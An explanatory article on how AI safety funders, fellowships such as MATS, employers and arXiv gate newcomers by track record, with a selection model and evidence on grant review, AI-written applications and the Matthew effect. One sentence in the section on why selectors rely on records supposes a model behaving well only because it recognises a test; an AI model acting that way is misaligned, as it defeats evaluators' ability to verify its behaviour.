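# Track-record gating and the entry of newcomers into AI safety research

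## What is track-record gating, and where does AI safety use it?

Track-record gating is the practice of deciding who may enter a field, receive its funding, or publish in its venues based on what they have already done. A track record is the evidence of past work that an applicant can show, such as publications, earlier grants, jobs, and references. Almost every funder and employer considers this evidence. It becomes gating when selectors require a track record or weight it so heavily that people without one are rarely accepted.

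The practice is common across science and in hiring generally. It matters to AI safety, the research field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and to AI alignment, the part of that field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The field is young and growing quickly, so many of the people who could contribute to it have spent their careers on something else. A fairly small number of funders and fellowships decide which of them get paid to work in it.

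Suppose two people apply for the same alignment grant. One finished a mathematics degree last summer and has published nothing. The other has worked on the economics of auctions for twenty years and has forty papers. Both are newcomers, because neither has a field-specific record, meaning past work in AI safety itself. The graduate is a beginner, with no work for a selector to assess. The economist is a cross-disciplinary entrant, and a selector may not know how to assess the papers or may doubt that skill with auctions carries over. A funder who wants some proof of ability will take the economist and turn down the graduate, while a funder who wants alignment papers will turn down both.

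A track record is one piece of evidence among several if a strong proposal or a high test score can make up for not having one, and a condition if selectors reject applicants without one before reading their proposals. Some calls are formally open to everyone but in practice fund only people the selectors have heard of, which is difficult to spot from outside.

### Two errors, and how to measure them

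Selectors can admit someone who then fails or reject someone who would have succeeded, but they normally see only the first mistake. They notice when a fellow takes up a desk, a stipend and several hours a week of someone's time and produces nothing. They usually don't find out that a rejected applicant would have succeeded, because she goes back to her old job and nobody at the programme hears of her again.

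So selectors learn from the failures they see and become stricter. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with senior researchers, is unusually open about this. In a review of the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) wrote that some fellows were unlikely to do research good enough to justify mentoring them, and concluded that MATS could select more strictly. They wrote, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant," because mentors' time was their scarcest resource.

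That position is defensible, but it is in tension with another premise in the same review, that a few exceptional fellows account for most of the impact. If so, a programme's worst mistake is to turn away one of those few, and it can't tell when it has done so. Rocket and colleagues did concede that a demanding application puts off some promising people.

Some good applicants miss out because there are too few places, even when selection works well. If a programme has 50 places and 1,000 applicants, 150 of whom would do excellent work, even a perfect selector has to reject 100 of those 150. Only more places would help them. The gate is at fault when a weaker applicant gets a place that a stronger one should have had. Repeat applications offer slight evidence that this happens. MATS tells candidates that it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times, though some of them will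 have improved between applications.

*Predictive validity* is how closely a selection measure tracks later performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If publication counts correlate at 0.3 with later performance, an applicant in the top half on publications has roughly a 60% chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

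*AUC* (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a measure with an AUC of 0.7 ranks a random past fellow who succeeded above a random one who didn't seven times in ten. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*Range restriction* causes the most trouble. Selectors observe performance only among the people they admitted, and those people resemble each other on whatever got them in. If a fellowship takes only applicants with three or more papers, paper counts may look useless among its fellows even though they sorted the whole pool quite well. The distortion can be large. Say a measure correlates with performance at r = 0.5 among all applicants, and the programme admits the top 5% on that measure. Among those admitted the correlation becomes

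r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

where u is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. For normally distributed scores u is about 0.37 here, and the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.21. So a weak correlation inside a very selective programme is poor evidence that the measure doesn't work. It can even turn negative, if selectors let in people with thin records only when something else about them was outstanding.

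### Grants

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that both does and funds AI safety research, comes close to making a track record a strict requirement for funding. It runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder. In June 2026, its *Grantmaking* page said the programme could consider only researchers "nominated by experts with a strong track record", which could mean the experts' track record or the researchers'. FAR.AI gives "limited evaluation capacity" as the reason and promises public calls for proposals soon. The grants it lists include work at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich.

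Nomination saves FAR.AI the work of reading strangers' proposals by letting people who already know the candidates make the first selection. Under this rule, our economist can't apply until she has met someone who can nominate her, however good her idea is.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) treats an applicant's track record as evidence. Its managers say in *Our grantmaking process* (February 2026 version) that they favour candidates with a record of valuable work, especially in an area related to the application. They are also "very open to applicants who have no prior experience specifically in AI Safety", as long as other signals suggest the person may do great work. This presumably helps the economist more than the graduate, since the most obvious other signal is success elsewhere. One manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers may add their own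 scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold between 2.5 and 3. The record isn't scored separately, so an applicant can't tell how much it counted.

The most welcoming language came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. It offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy promised to answer within two weeks. The call closed in April 2025.

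It's worth looking at which topics the call favoured, though. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and acknowledged a bias toward areas its own evaluators knew. It set a high bar for three of them, among them conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. A philosopher or an economist would probably find those two the easiest ways in. Somebody who could run experiments on language models had a much wider choice. So a call can ask for no record at all and still suit some newcomers far better than others. (Some funders go looking for people in other disciplines, as the UK government's Alignment Project does.)

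Responsibility for small grants to individuals passed to others in August 2026, when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the outgoing managers wished to preserve a well-known place where individuals with early-stage projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". The same post expresses doubt that evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and puts more weight on noticing important things that others have underrated. FAR.AI gives that same shortage of evaluators' time as the reason for its nomination rule, though at a much smaller scale.

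The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications from anyone, the opposite of FAR.AI's approach. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers expect a meaningful share of their best grants to go to projects they wouldn't have known to ask for. A nomination system can't find those projects. EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and says applications are always open. But the fund started with only about $1 million. Most of the old fund's remaining money was to be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that the ARM Fund has also joined, where evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Applications there are rolling, but a newcomer still needs an evaluator to see the project's value.

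### The complaint about unwritten criteria

Public rules are of limited use if nobody outside knows how selectors apply them. In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group, which several large AI safety funders had turned down, published a long attack on their methods. He named the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy. He charged that they judge applications informally, with no written rubric that gives a set number of points to each criterion. He had spent years running such rubrics for homelessness services in the western United States, where applicants could see everybody's scores. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, told his group in a rejection letter that its lobbying record was not strong enough, without indicating what would have been.

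In reply, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and said his fund deliberately brought together people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game explicit targets, for instance by holding hundreds of useless meetings if meetings were counted. A third had once liked the idea of estimating how much risk each grant averts, but had since decided that such estimates are too hard to get right and that funders mostly have to make qualitative best guesses. The complainant had sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing. He said he received some helpful corrections, but none changed his main point.

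He was a disappointed applicant whose organisation had run out of money, which is a reason to discount his criticism somewhat. He also acknowledged facts that weaken it: Open Philanthropy published six considerations for its governance grants, including track record, and the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications on the same −5 to +5 scale as the ARM Fund. The first manager's reply is weaker than his criticism, because formal rubrics exist elsewhere in philanthropy. The AI safety funders did not publish how much weight they gave each consideration, so a newcomer could not tell whether lacking a track record would slightly hurt an application or rule it out.

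But a rubric wouldn't necessarily help newcomers. One of the complaint's recommendations is that funders describe the experience they want an applicant's staff to have and award points for it. That would put the preference for track records in writing, so people could at least argue about it. It would also make the preference harder to set aside for an unusual applicant, although the proposal lets grantmakers overrule the points if they explain why.

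### Fellowships

Most people picture a newcomer starting in a fellowship, and the best documented is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Its fellows work under mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. It has seven tracks, ranging from empirical research to policy and biosecurity. Each track contains several streams, each consisting of a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows.

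It has become much harder to get in.

| Cohort | Share accepted | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | applicants to the first open round |
| Summer 2023 | about 15% | 461 applicants |
| Winter 2023–24 | about 15% | 429 applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | first-stage applicants (about 7% of those who completed every stage) |

The summer 2023 figure is based on the 69 people whom MATS admitted to a preliminary training phase, 60 of whom went on to do research. Acceptance rates in that cohort also varied by mentor, from 0% to 31%, and one mentor accepted nobody because they judged no application good enough.

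An acceptance rate can fall entirely because applications grow faster than places, so a falling rate does not show that track records count for more than they used to. It does mean that selectors now turn away many plausible applicants. Even in winter 2023–24, when the rate was three times higher, MATS staff described the applicants who narrowly missed out as generally quite talented. The acceptance rate for prospective MATS mentors has also fallen, from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

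MATS currently advises that the strongest candidates show commitment to the mission, have credible references, and have "a track record of research or competency" that fits the stream they want to join. The words "or competency" leave room for people without papers, and MATS also tests applicants directly. It reports admitting undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers and senior policy people. By the test above, MATS uses track records as evidence, though it apparently gives them considerable weight.

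The same advice includes ways to build a record: joining another research programme such as SPAR or PIBBSS, taking a technical boot camp, publishing blog posts and cultivating references. One fellowship thus becomes a qualification for the next. This is reasonable advice for a 22-year-old, but a year of collecting junior credentials is a much bigger demand on someone in mid-career with a salary and a mortgage. One self-described atypical applicant, who had no doctorate, coding skills or background in AI, wrote of struggling to find any MATS mentor who wanted a person to sit and think, since most seemed to want very specific hypotheses tested. This is only one anecdote, but it fits a programme in which each mentor picks applicants for his or her own project.

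Fellows who had each just beaten five or six other applicants for a place in a programme still worried about their publication records. Rocket and colleagues reported that 75% of fellows at the end of the summer 2023 programme named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful alignment career. By then it was the most common obstacle, and more fellows named it than at the start. In the winter 2023–24 cohort the share was still above 60%. These figures are dated, and they reflect what fellows feared rather than what employers did. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fellows may have learned about an obstacle they had underestimated, or may have turned to it after overcoming earlier ones.

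### Jobs

Hiring is much less well documented. Employers advertise posts but mostly don't publish how much their hiring panels care about past work. One exception is *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which advertises for a grantmaker and lists the two most important qualities as agency, meaning taking initiative without being asked, and knowledge of the field. Neither is a track record, and an outsider could acquire the knowledge by reading, although it comes far more easily to people who already work in the field.

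Assessments by MATS mentors also suggest, indirectly, that publications aren't enough to get a job on a safety team at an AI lab, though they may be necessary or merely helpful. In winter 2023–24, the mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get an offer from such a team. If they were right, a fair number of fellows could have written a good paper but not got an offer.

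### Publication

Newcomers build a track record by publishing, so gates on publishing matter more than they might seem to. The AI Alignment Forum, a central site for technical discussion, has long let anyone read but only members post. Outsiders write on LessWrong, a larger and more open companion forum. Good posts there can be moved to the Alignment Forum, and their writers tend to become members afterwards. Membership is technically conditional, but a stranger can meet the condition by writing something good in public.

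arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research first appears, asks for something harder to produce alone. New authors need an endorsement, and until recently an email address from a recognised university or institute was enough to secure one. That ended on 21 January 2026, under a change arXiv announced in its *latest news*. A first-time author now needs an established arXiv author in the same field to vouch for them. The wording for mathematics, in *Math Endorsement*, shows how the exemption works: an account may get automatic endorsement if its holder has an institutional address and has also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

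The requirement applies again whenever an author moves to a new category, so a physicist with fifty physics preprints may need somebody to vouch for her before she can post her first paper in computer science. This gate is field-specific but low. Endorsers only have to check that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, not that the results are correct. But arXiv advises authors to find an endorser they know personally, and somebody arriving from another discipline often knows nobody in the new field.

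Potential endorsers have grown warier too. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus reports in his *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* that he gets more requests because of generative AI. He requires strangers to pass three checks, the first of which is having a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity.

Gating is a response to real pressure on moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools have made papers much quicker to write, and volunteer moderators can't keep up. arXiv has also restricted review articles and position papers in computer science, as 404 Media reported. This may affect entrants from other disciplines most, since their natural first paper is an essay on what economics or biology has to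 offer.

arXiv's newest measure works differently. Since 1 October 2026 it has capped submissions, at two a month to begin with. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits and not to every author, so large collaborations can get round it by taking turns. It covers every submitter in every category, whatever they have published before, and a newcomer with one good paper will never notice it.

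## Why do selectors rely on track records, and how well do records predict?

Selectors rely on track records partly because they receive more applications than they have time to review. FAR.AI gives that reason for its nomination rule, and MATS gave a similar one for selecting more strictly. Selectors also have quite strong reasons beyond convenience.

### The case for records

Track records are hard to fake. Anyone can claim in an application to be careful and persistent, but a published paper took months to produce and usually got past co-authors and referees. Its author also finished it before the selector advertised the place, so it wasn't written to please that particular panel. In the standard economic account, which goes back to Michael Spence in 1973, a signal is informative if able people find it easier to produce than others do, because they will then produce more of it. *Making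 Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this account to job applications, and good research seems to fit it too.

Records are also quick to read. If a publication list takes ten minutes, one person can get through 1,000 applicants in about four working weeks, compared with about a year if they read a proposal from each applicant and each takes two hours to read properly.

A track record also shows that a researcher finishes projects. Many research projects are abandoned partway through, and a funder can't tell from a proposal whether the applicant will keep working through the tedious final stage.

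These reasons probably carry more weight in AI safety than in most fields, because results are hard to verify. Suppose a researcher claims that a new training method makes a model more honest. Checking that could take another team months, and the model might be behaving well only because it recognises the test. Few people are qualified to do this checking, and they are busy with their own research. A funder who can't easily verify the work has more reason to ask who did it, especially if a developer might rely on a wrong answer.

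### How a fair selector ends up rejecting newcomers

In a simple model, applicants' ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The selector can't observe ability, but she sees pieces of relevant past work, each of which is a signal equal to the applicant's ability plus random error with variance 4. Four-fifths of the variation between individual pieces of work therefore comes from luck, co-authors, choice of topic and other factors besides ability.

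Averaging n signals cuts the error variance to 4/n. Her best estimate of ability is the average signal multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from ability:

estimate = average × 1/(1 + 4/n) = average × n/(n + 4)

She pulls every average toward 0, the group mean, and more strongly when she has less evidence. Her estimates have a variance of n/(n + 4). If she admits anyone whose estimate exceeds 1, an applicant's chance of admission is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/√(n/(n + 4)).

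An incumbent with 8 signals has a weight of 8/12, or 0.67. The standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of the weight, 0.82, so the bar is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean and 11.0% of incumbents pass. A newcomer with 1 signal has a weight of 1/5 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the bar is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean and 1.3% of newcomers pass.

| Applicant | Signals | Weight on the average | Average signal needed | Chance of passing | Chance if true ability is 2 |
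|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 8 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 11.0% | 76% |
| Newcomer | 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.3% | 7% |
| Newcomer who also takes a test | 5 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 9.0% | 59% |

The selector is unbiased. She knows the two groups are equally able and holds both to the same standard. With perfect information, she would admit 15.9% of each group. Economists call the result statistical discrimination. Telling her to be fairer won't fix it, because she is already using the information she has correctly.

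More information removes most of the newcomer's disadvantage. If she takes a test that yields four further signals, each as informative as a paper, her chance of being selected rises to 9.0%. Such a test is demanding, and someone has to write and grade it.

The last column of the table should worry a funder. A person whose true ability is 2 is better than about 98% of applicants. She gets in three times out of four with a record but almost never without one.

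The gap also depends heavily on how strict the selector is. Incumbents pass about twice as often as newcomers with a bar of 0.5 (27% against 13%), and about eighty times as often with a bar of 1.5 (3.3% against 0.04%). So a programme that becomes more selective can shut out nearly all its newcomers without giving records more weight. With a bar below the group average, the effect reverses and a thin record helps, but no competitive fellowship sets its bar that low.

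Comparing the people who were admitted won't reveal the problem either. In this model, admitted incumbents have an average ability of 1.39 and admitted newcomers 1.16. A programme that looked at its own results would find the newcomers a bit weaker and might conclude that it had been too lenient with them.

The selector's rule is right if she wants the highest average ability, but it may be wrong if, as MATS staff believe, a few exceptional people produce most of the value. If a newcomer and an incumbent both have an estimated ability of 1, the newcomer has a 13% chance of a true ability above 2, compared with 4% for the incumbent, because the newcomer's true ability is more likely to be far above or below the estimate.

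The economist with forty papers on auctions is harder to assess. If skill at auction theory correlates with skill at alignment at 0.5 (an illustrative figure), then even a perfect measure of her skill at auction theory gives the selector only about as much information as 1.3 alignment papers, and she passes 2.3% of the time. Another forty auction papers wouldn't help, because the selector is unsure whether the skill transfers.

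### Evidence from hiring

For a century, industrial psychologists have studied how well selection measures predict. The accepted answers changed in 2022, when Paul Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had mishandled range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the revised validities as often quite different from the earlier ones.

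Scaling a correlation up is right when employers used the test being studied to choose whom to hire, as in the earlier example where 0.5 shrank to 0.21. But many of these studies tested people whom employers had already hired on other grounds, and their scores are about as spread out as applicants' scores. In that case, a correlation of 0.21 would already be roughly correct, and scaling it up would more than double it.

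Removing most of those corrections also changed the ranking of the methods. Cognitive ability tests had long been considered the best predictor of job performance. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), reports that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, may now hold that place. Hough and Oswald note in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that, in the revised figures, methods with job-specific content usually predict performance better than general ones.

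Critics replied that making no correction goes too far the other way and that the new estimates rest on too many judgement calls, so the exact validities are still in dispute. The pattern Hough and Oswald describe remains useful here because a track record combines things that differ a lot in how close they are to the job. An alignment paper is a sample of alignment research, while three years at a well-known lab or a warm letter from a famous supervisor is further from the work itself. A selector who counts all of these as "track record" is mixing good evidence with weaker evidence. None of this evidence is about research careers in particular, so it should be applied to them with some caution.

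### Evidence from grant review

For research, the best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels score proposals and later output is public. Panels see the whole application, including the applicant's track record, so comparing their scores with later output tests expert judgement, not track records alone.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research project grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reported that a score ten points worse was associated with a 19% lower chance of a high-impact publication and a 14% lower chance of a patent.

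Li and Agha controlled for each investigator's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and degrees, and still found that those with better review scores tended to do better afterwards. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposal, or from what they knew about the person, that a CV doesn't contain, and selectors who read only the CV would miss it.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less impressive as predictors. Among the 102,740 funded grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, each percentile point worse went with 0.13 fewer publications and about 10 fewer citations, but scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. That is a correlation of roughly 0.09, which means a grant with a better-than-median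 score has about a 53% chance of above-median output. The paper also cites a study of 1,492 grants at the NIH's heart institute that had found no correlation.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. With 100,000 grants, even a weak correlation is statistically significant. Both papers also cover only funded grants, and this range restriction lowers the correlation they can measure. If the NIH funded strictly the top fifth of applications, a correlation of 0.09 among the winners would imply about 0.19 across the whole pool, which is still weak. This suggests that experts can tell good applications from bad ones but are close to guessing when they rank the good ones. A selector who uses publication counts to choose between two strong candidates is making the kind of distinction that this evidence doesn't support.

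Reviewers don't agree with each other much either. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, reports that different reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 on average across 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. Two signals about the same person correlate at 0.2 in the model above, so its assumed level of noise is plausible. Members of the final panels agreed more, with a correlation of 0.38.

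How well reviewers judge a project also depends on how close they are to the work. Danielle Li, the first author of the 2015 study, found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could lower the quality of the research that gets funded. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that reviewers from closely related fields who had cited an applicant's work were better at spotting projects that went on to collect citations.

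This is a reason to let established alignment researchers choose who enters the field. But an applicant whose work none of the reviewers has cited is at a disadvantage, both because they judge her less accurately and because they aren't biased in favor of her topic. The American Economic Association adds in its summary of the study that a clubby-looking field may discourage people from applying.

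### AI-written applications

A newcomer with one paper relies mostly on the rest of her application. If the model includes a written proposal as one more signal, as noisy as a paper, her chance of passing rises from 1.3% to 4.2%, while the incumbent's rises from 11.0% to 11.5%. If language models then made proposals worthless as evidence, the newcomer would lose about 70% of her chance, while the incumbent's would barely change.

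Something like this has already happened in the market for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short tasks and attach a brief written pitch. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released about midway through this period. They used a language model to score each pitch on nine criteria, mainly how closely it addressed the particular job.

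Before ChatGPT, a pitch one standard deviation better helped a worker get hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value better pitches, because the hired workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the same improvement was worth about $15 and no longer predicted who did well. Pitches written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for pitches before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written pitches, those that workers had spent longer on scored slightly lower.

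Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which pitches carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Employers seem to have gone back to relying on records. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation, measured as an equivalent price cut, rose from about $28 to about $46. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tested this more directly, using 5.8 million bids on the same site from around the April 2023 launch of its AI writing tool. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (the employer starting a private chat) fell by 52%, while the link between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%. The shift toward reputation appeared in who got a chat but not in who got the job, and the overall hiring rate didn't change.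 Cui and colleagues note that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers.

Employers also discounted letters that workers had written without the tool, and the link between those letters and callbacks fell by 36%. A newcomer can't protect herself by writing her own application, because nobody can tell that she did. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to letters by about half, while inexperienced employers cut it by about 29%.

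After ChatGPT, employers relied more on workers' reputations because that was what they still had to go on. Reputation still predicted five-star work, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Hiring on a gig site is very different from selecting research fellows, and one experiment with recruiters had somewhat different results. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models came to value good human-written letters more. That helps a newcomer only if recruiters can recognise such letters.

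Funders have the same problem on a larger scale. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports on an analysis of 12 research funders by Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives increases ranging from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, so applications were better, or at least better written.

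Rees and Wilsdon don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and other things were changing. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% in the latest round, to 7,710, but Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the council had also raised the eligibility limit from seven to ten years after the doctorate. Applications had already grown by 22.4% in the previous round, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025).

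More polished proposals may be hiding weaker ideas. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards at the NIH and the US National Science Foundation. AI use was associated with more generic proposals that often repeated earlier projects. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* adds that few of the papers from such grants were hits.

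As the model would predict, Rees and Wilsdon urge funders to shift the emphasis from written proposals to the investigator, the team and their previous work. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) quotes Rees asking, at a seminar in June, for judgement by "track record as appropriate to a researcher's career stage". That qualification protects young researchers but not our economist, who is twenty years into her career and has no record in the new field. RoRI's account does warn against concentrating money on people who have already succeeded, and against bias toward established fields.

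In *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, the statistician Adrian Barnett (2026) observes that funders have always lacked information about the skills of early-career researchers and may soon lack it about all applicants. He wants alternatives that reward human effort.

The AI tools that write proposals also help write papers, so long publication lists are getting easier to produce and less reliable as evidence. Selectors who want evidence AI can't fake may start asking who knows the applicant, as arXiv now does with first-time authors. Referrals disadvantage outsiders even more than publication lists do, because someone with no contacts in the field can write a paper alone but needs another person to vouch for her.

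The largest funders have mostly not done this so far. The NIH announced in *Apply Responsibly* (2025) that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each investigator and would refuse those substantially developed by AI. Its notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, mentions investigators who had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications. The ban on AI-developed applications is probably unenforceable, as Rees and Wilsdon say of such bans in general, but the cap does not harm newcomers.

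In September 2026 the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), announced eight changes for the age of AI, none of which gives more weight to track records. UKRI will interview applicants for higher-risk awards, have applicants review each other's proposals in some large competitions, and test having its own staff do a first sift. Interviews give selectors new information about applicants they don't know, much as the test does in the model. The change most likely to hurt newcomers is the wider use of limits on applications. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, explains that these limits usually apply to institutions, and that one recent call let each organisation lead only one bid. Universities then have to choose whom to put forward, and the official review he cites found anecdotal evidence that they can be less experienced at choosing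 than funders are.

UKRI will also test AI-assisted assessment against its own past decisions. If that works, it would weaken the oldest reason for relying on records, that nobody has time to read everything else. Yusuf found that scores from Gemma 3 27B, a small and already dated open-weight model, had a correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, whose scores had a correlation of 0.24 with each other. The model did much worse against the final panels, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. A model at that level could help reject the weakest proposals but couldn't yet pick the winners.

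## Do track-record criteria favour people who are already established?

Early success in research funding leads to further success, and some of that is luck. But much of the advantage seems to arise before any reviewer reads an application, because people who lose the first time are less likely to apply again. The main studies measure how much past success helps, but none varies the weight that selectors give to track records, so they don't show what would happen if a funder gave records less weight.

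### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton based *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) partly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little. Merton took their testimony seriously because they benefited from this pattern. He named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more.

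Merton used the term "Matthew effect" mostly to describe how scientists get credit, for instance when two people make the same discovery or a senior and a junior scientist write a paper together. The term now also covers money and jobs, and it means that early success raises the chance of later success beyond what ability explains.

He also thought it was useful, because chemists at the time each read about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name helped them find work worth their attention. Selectors who are short of time could make a similar argument for track records.

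Merton's other example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière or Proust. He thought exclusions like these came less from bad judgement than from the fixed number of seats. But a scientist excluded for lack of a seat has a thinner record from then on than an equal who got one, and the next panel may not know why.

### Comparing people on either side of a funding line

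People who win early grants go on to win more grants. This pattern alone is weak evidence of a Matthew effect, in which early success itself brings later success, because the early winners would also win more grants later if they were better scientists.

Regression discontinuity can help separate the effect of winning a grant from the effect of ability. Suppose a funder scores 100 applicants and funds the top 20. The 20th and 21st probably hardly differ in ability, and a different reviewer could easily have swapped them, but only the 20th gets the money and a line on her CV. If the people ranked 20th in many such competitions do much better later than the people ranked 21st, winning probably caused the difference. Researchers can check this by confirming that the two groups looked alike beforehand and that there is no similar jump between the 19th and the 20th. The method only measures the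 effect of winning for people near the cutoff.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this method on the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. Its early-career grant gives recent PhDs €250,000, and its mid-career grant up to €800,000. The programme suits the method unusually well because every winner of an early-career grant scored higher than every rejected applicant. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants.

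| Later outcome | Just won the early grant | Just missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Applicants who narrowly won a first grant received more than twice as much from the major Dutch and European competitions over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed out, a difference of about €180,000. These figures exclude the first grant.

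Some of this gap comes from losers who didn't apply again, though most of them were still in academia and hadn't moved abroad. Based on the table, about 44% of the winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one, compared with 25% of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, 18% of them would have won, closing 8 points. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap.

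The rest comes from different success rates among those who did apply. Better research doesn't seem to explain this difference, because winners' publications and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff. Bol and colleagues think reviewers gave credit for the earlier award itself, though the grant may also have given winners time to write better proposals. They ask whether funders should keep showing reviewers an applicant's past awards. In the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol also asks whether earlier funding success should count as merit at all.

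A panel judging a second application can usually see the papers that helped win the first grant. If it also gives credit for the grant itself, it counts those papers twice and rewards the luck of having scored above the funding cutoff.

### A larger test with a smaller effect

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes from six funders: three in Canada, one in Austria, one in Luxembourg, and the Wellcome Trust in the UK.

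Among people who won early-career funding, 26% later won a later-career grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants near the funding line, the shares were about 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues attribute roughly 3 of the 11 percentage points to winning the early grant (the shares are rounded) and the rest to existing differences between the two groups. This supports the case for track records, since most of the gap in this data was not an effect of the grant.

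Only 1,699 applicants were close enough to the line to compare, and the result is uncertain. Given the data and the model, there is about a 9% chance that narrow winners had no real advantage. The reported p = 0.087 is this probability, not a conventional p-value.

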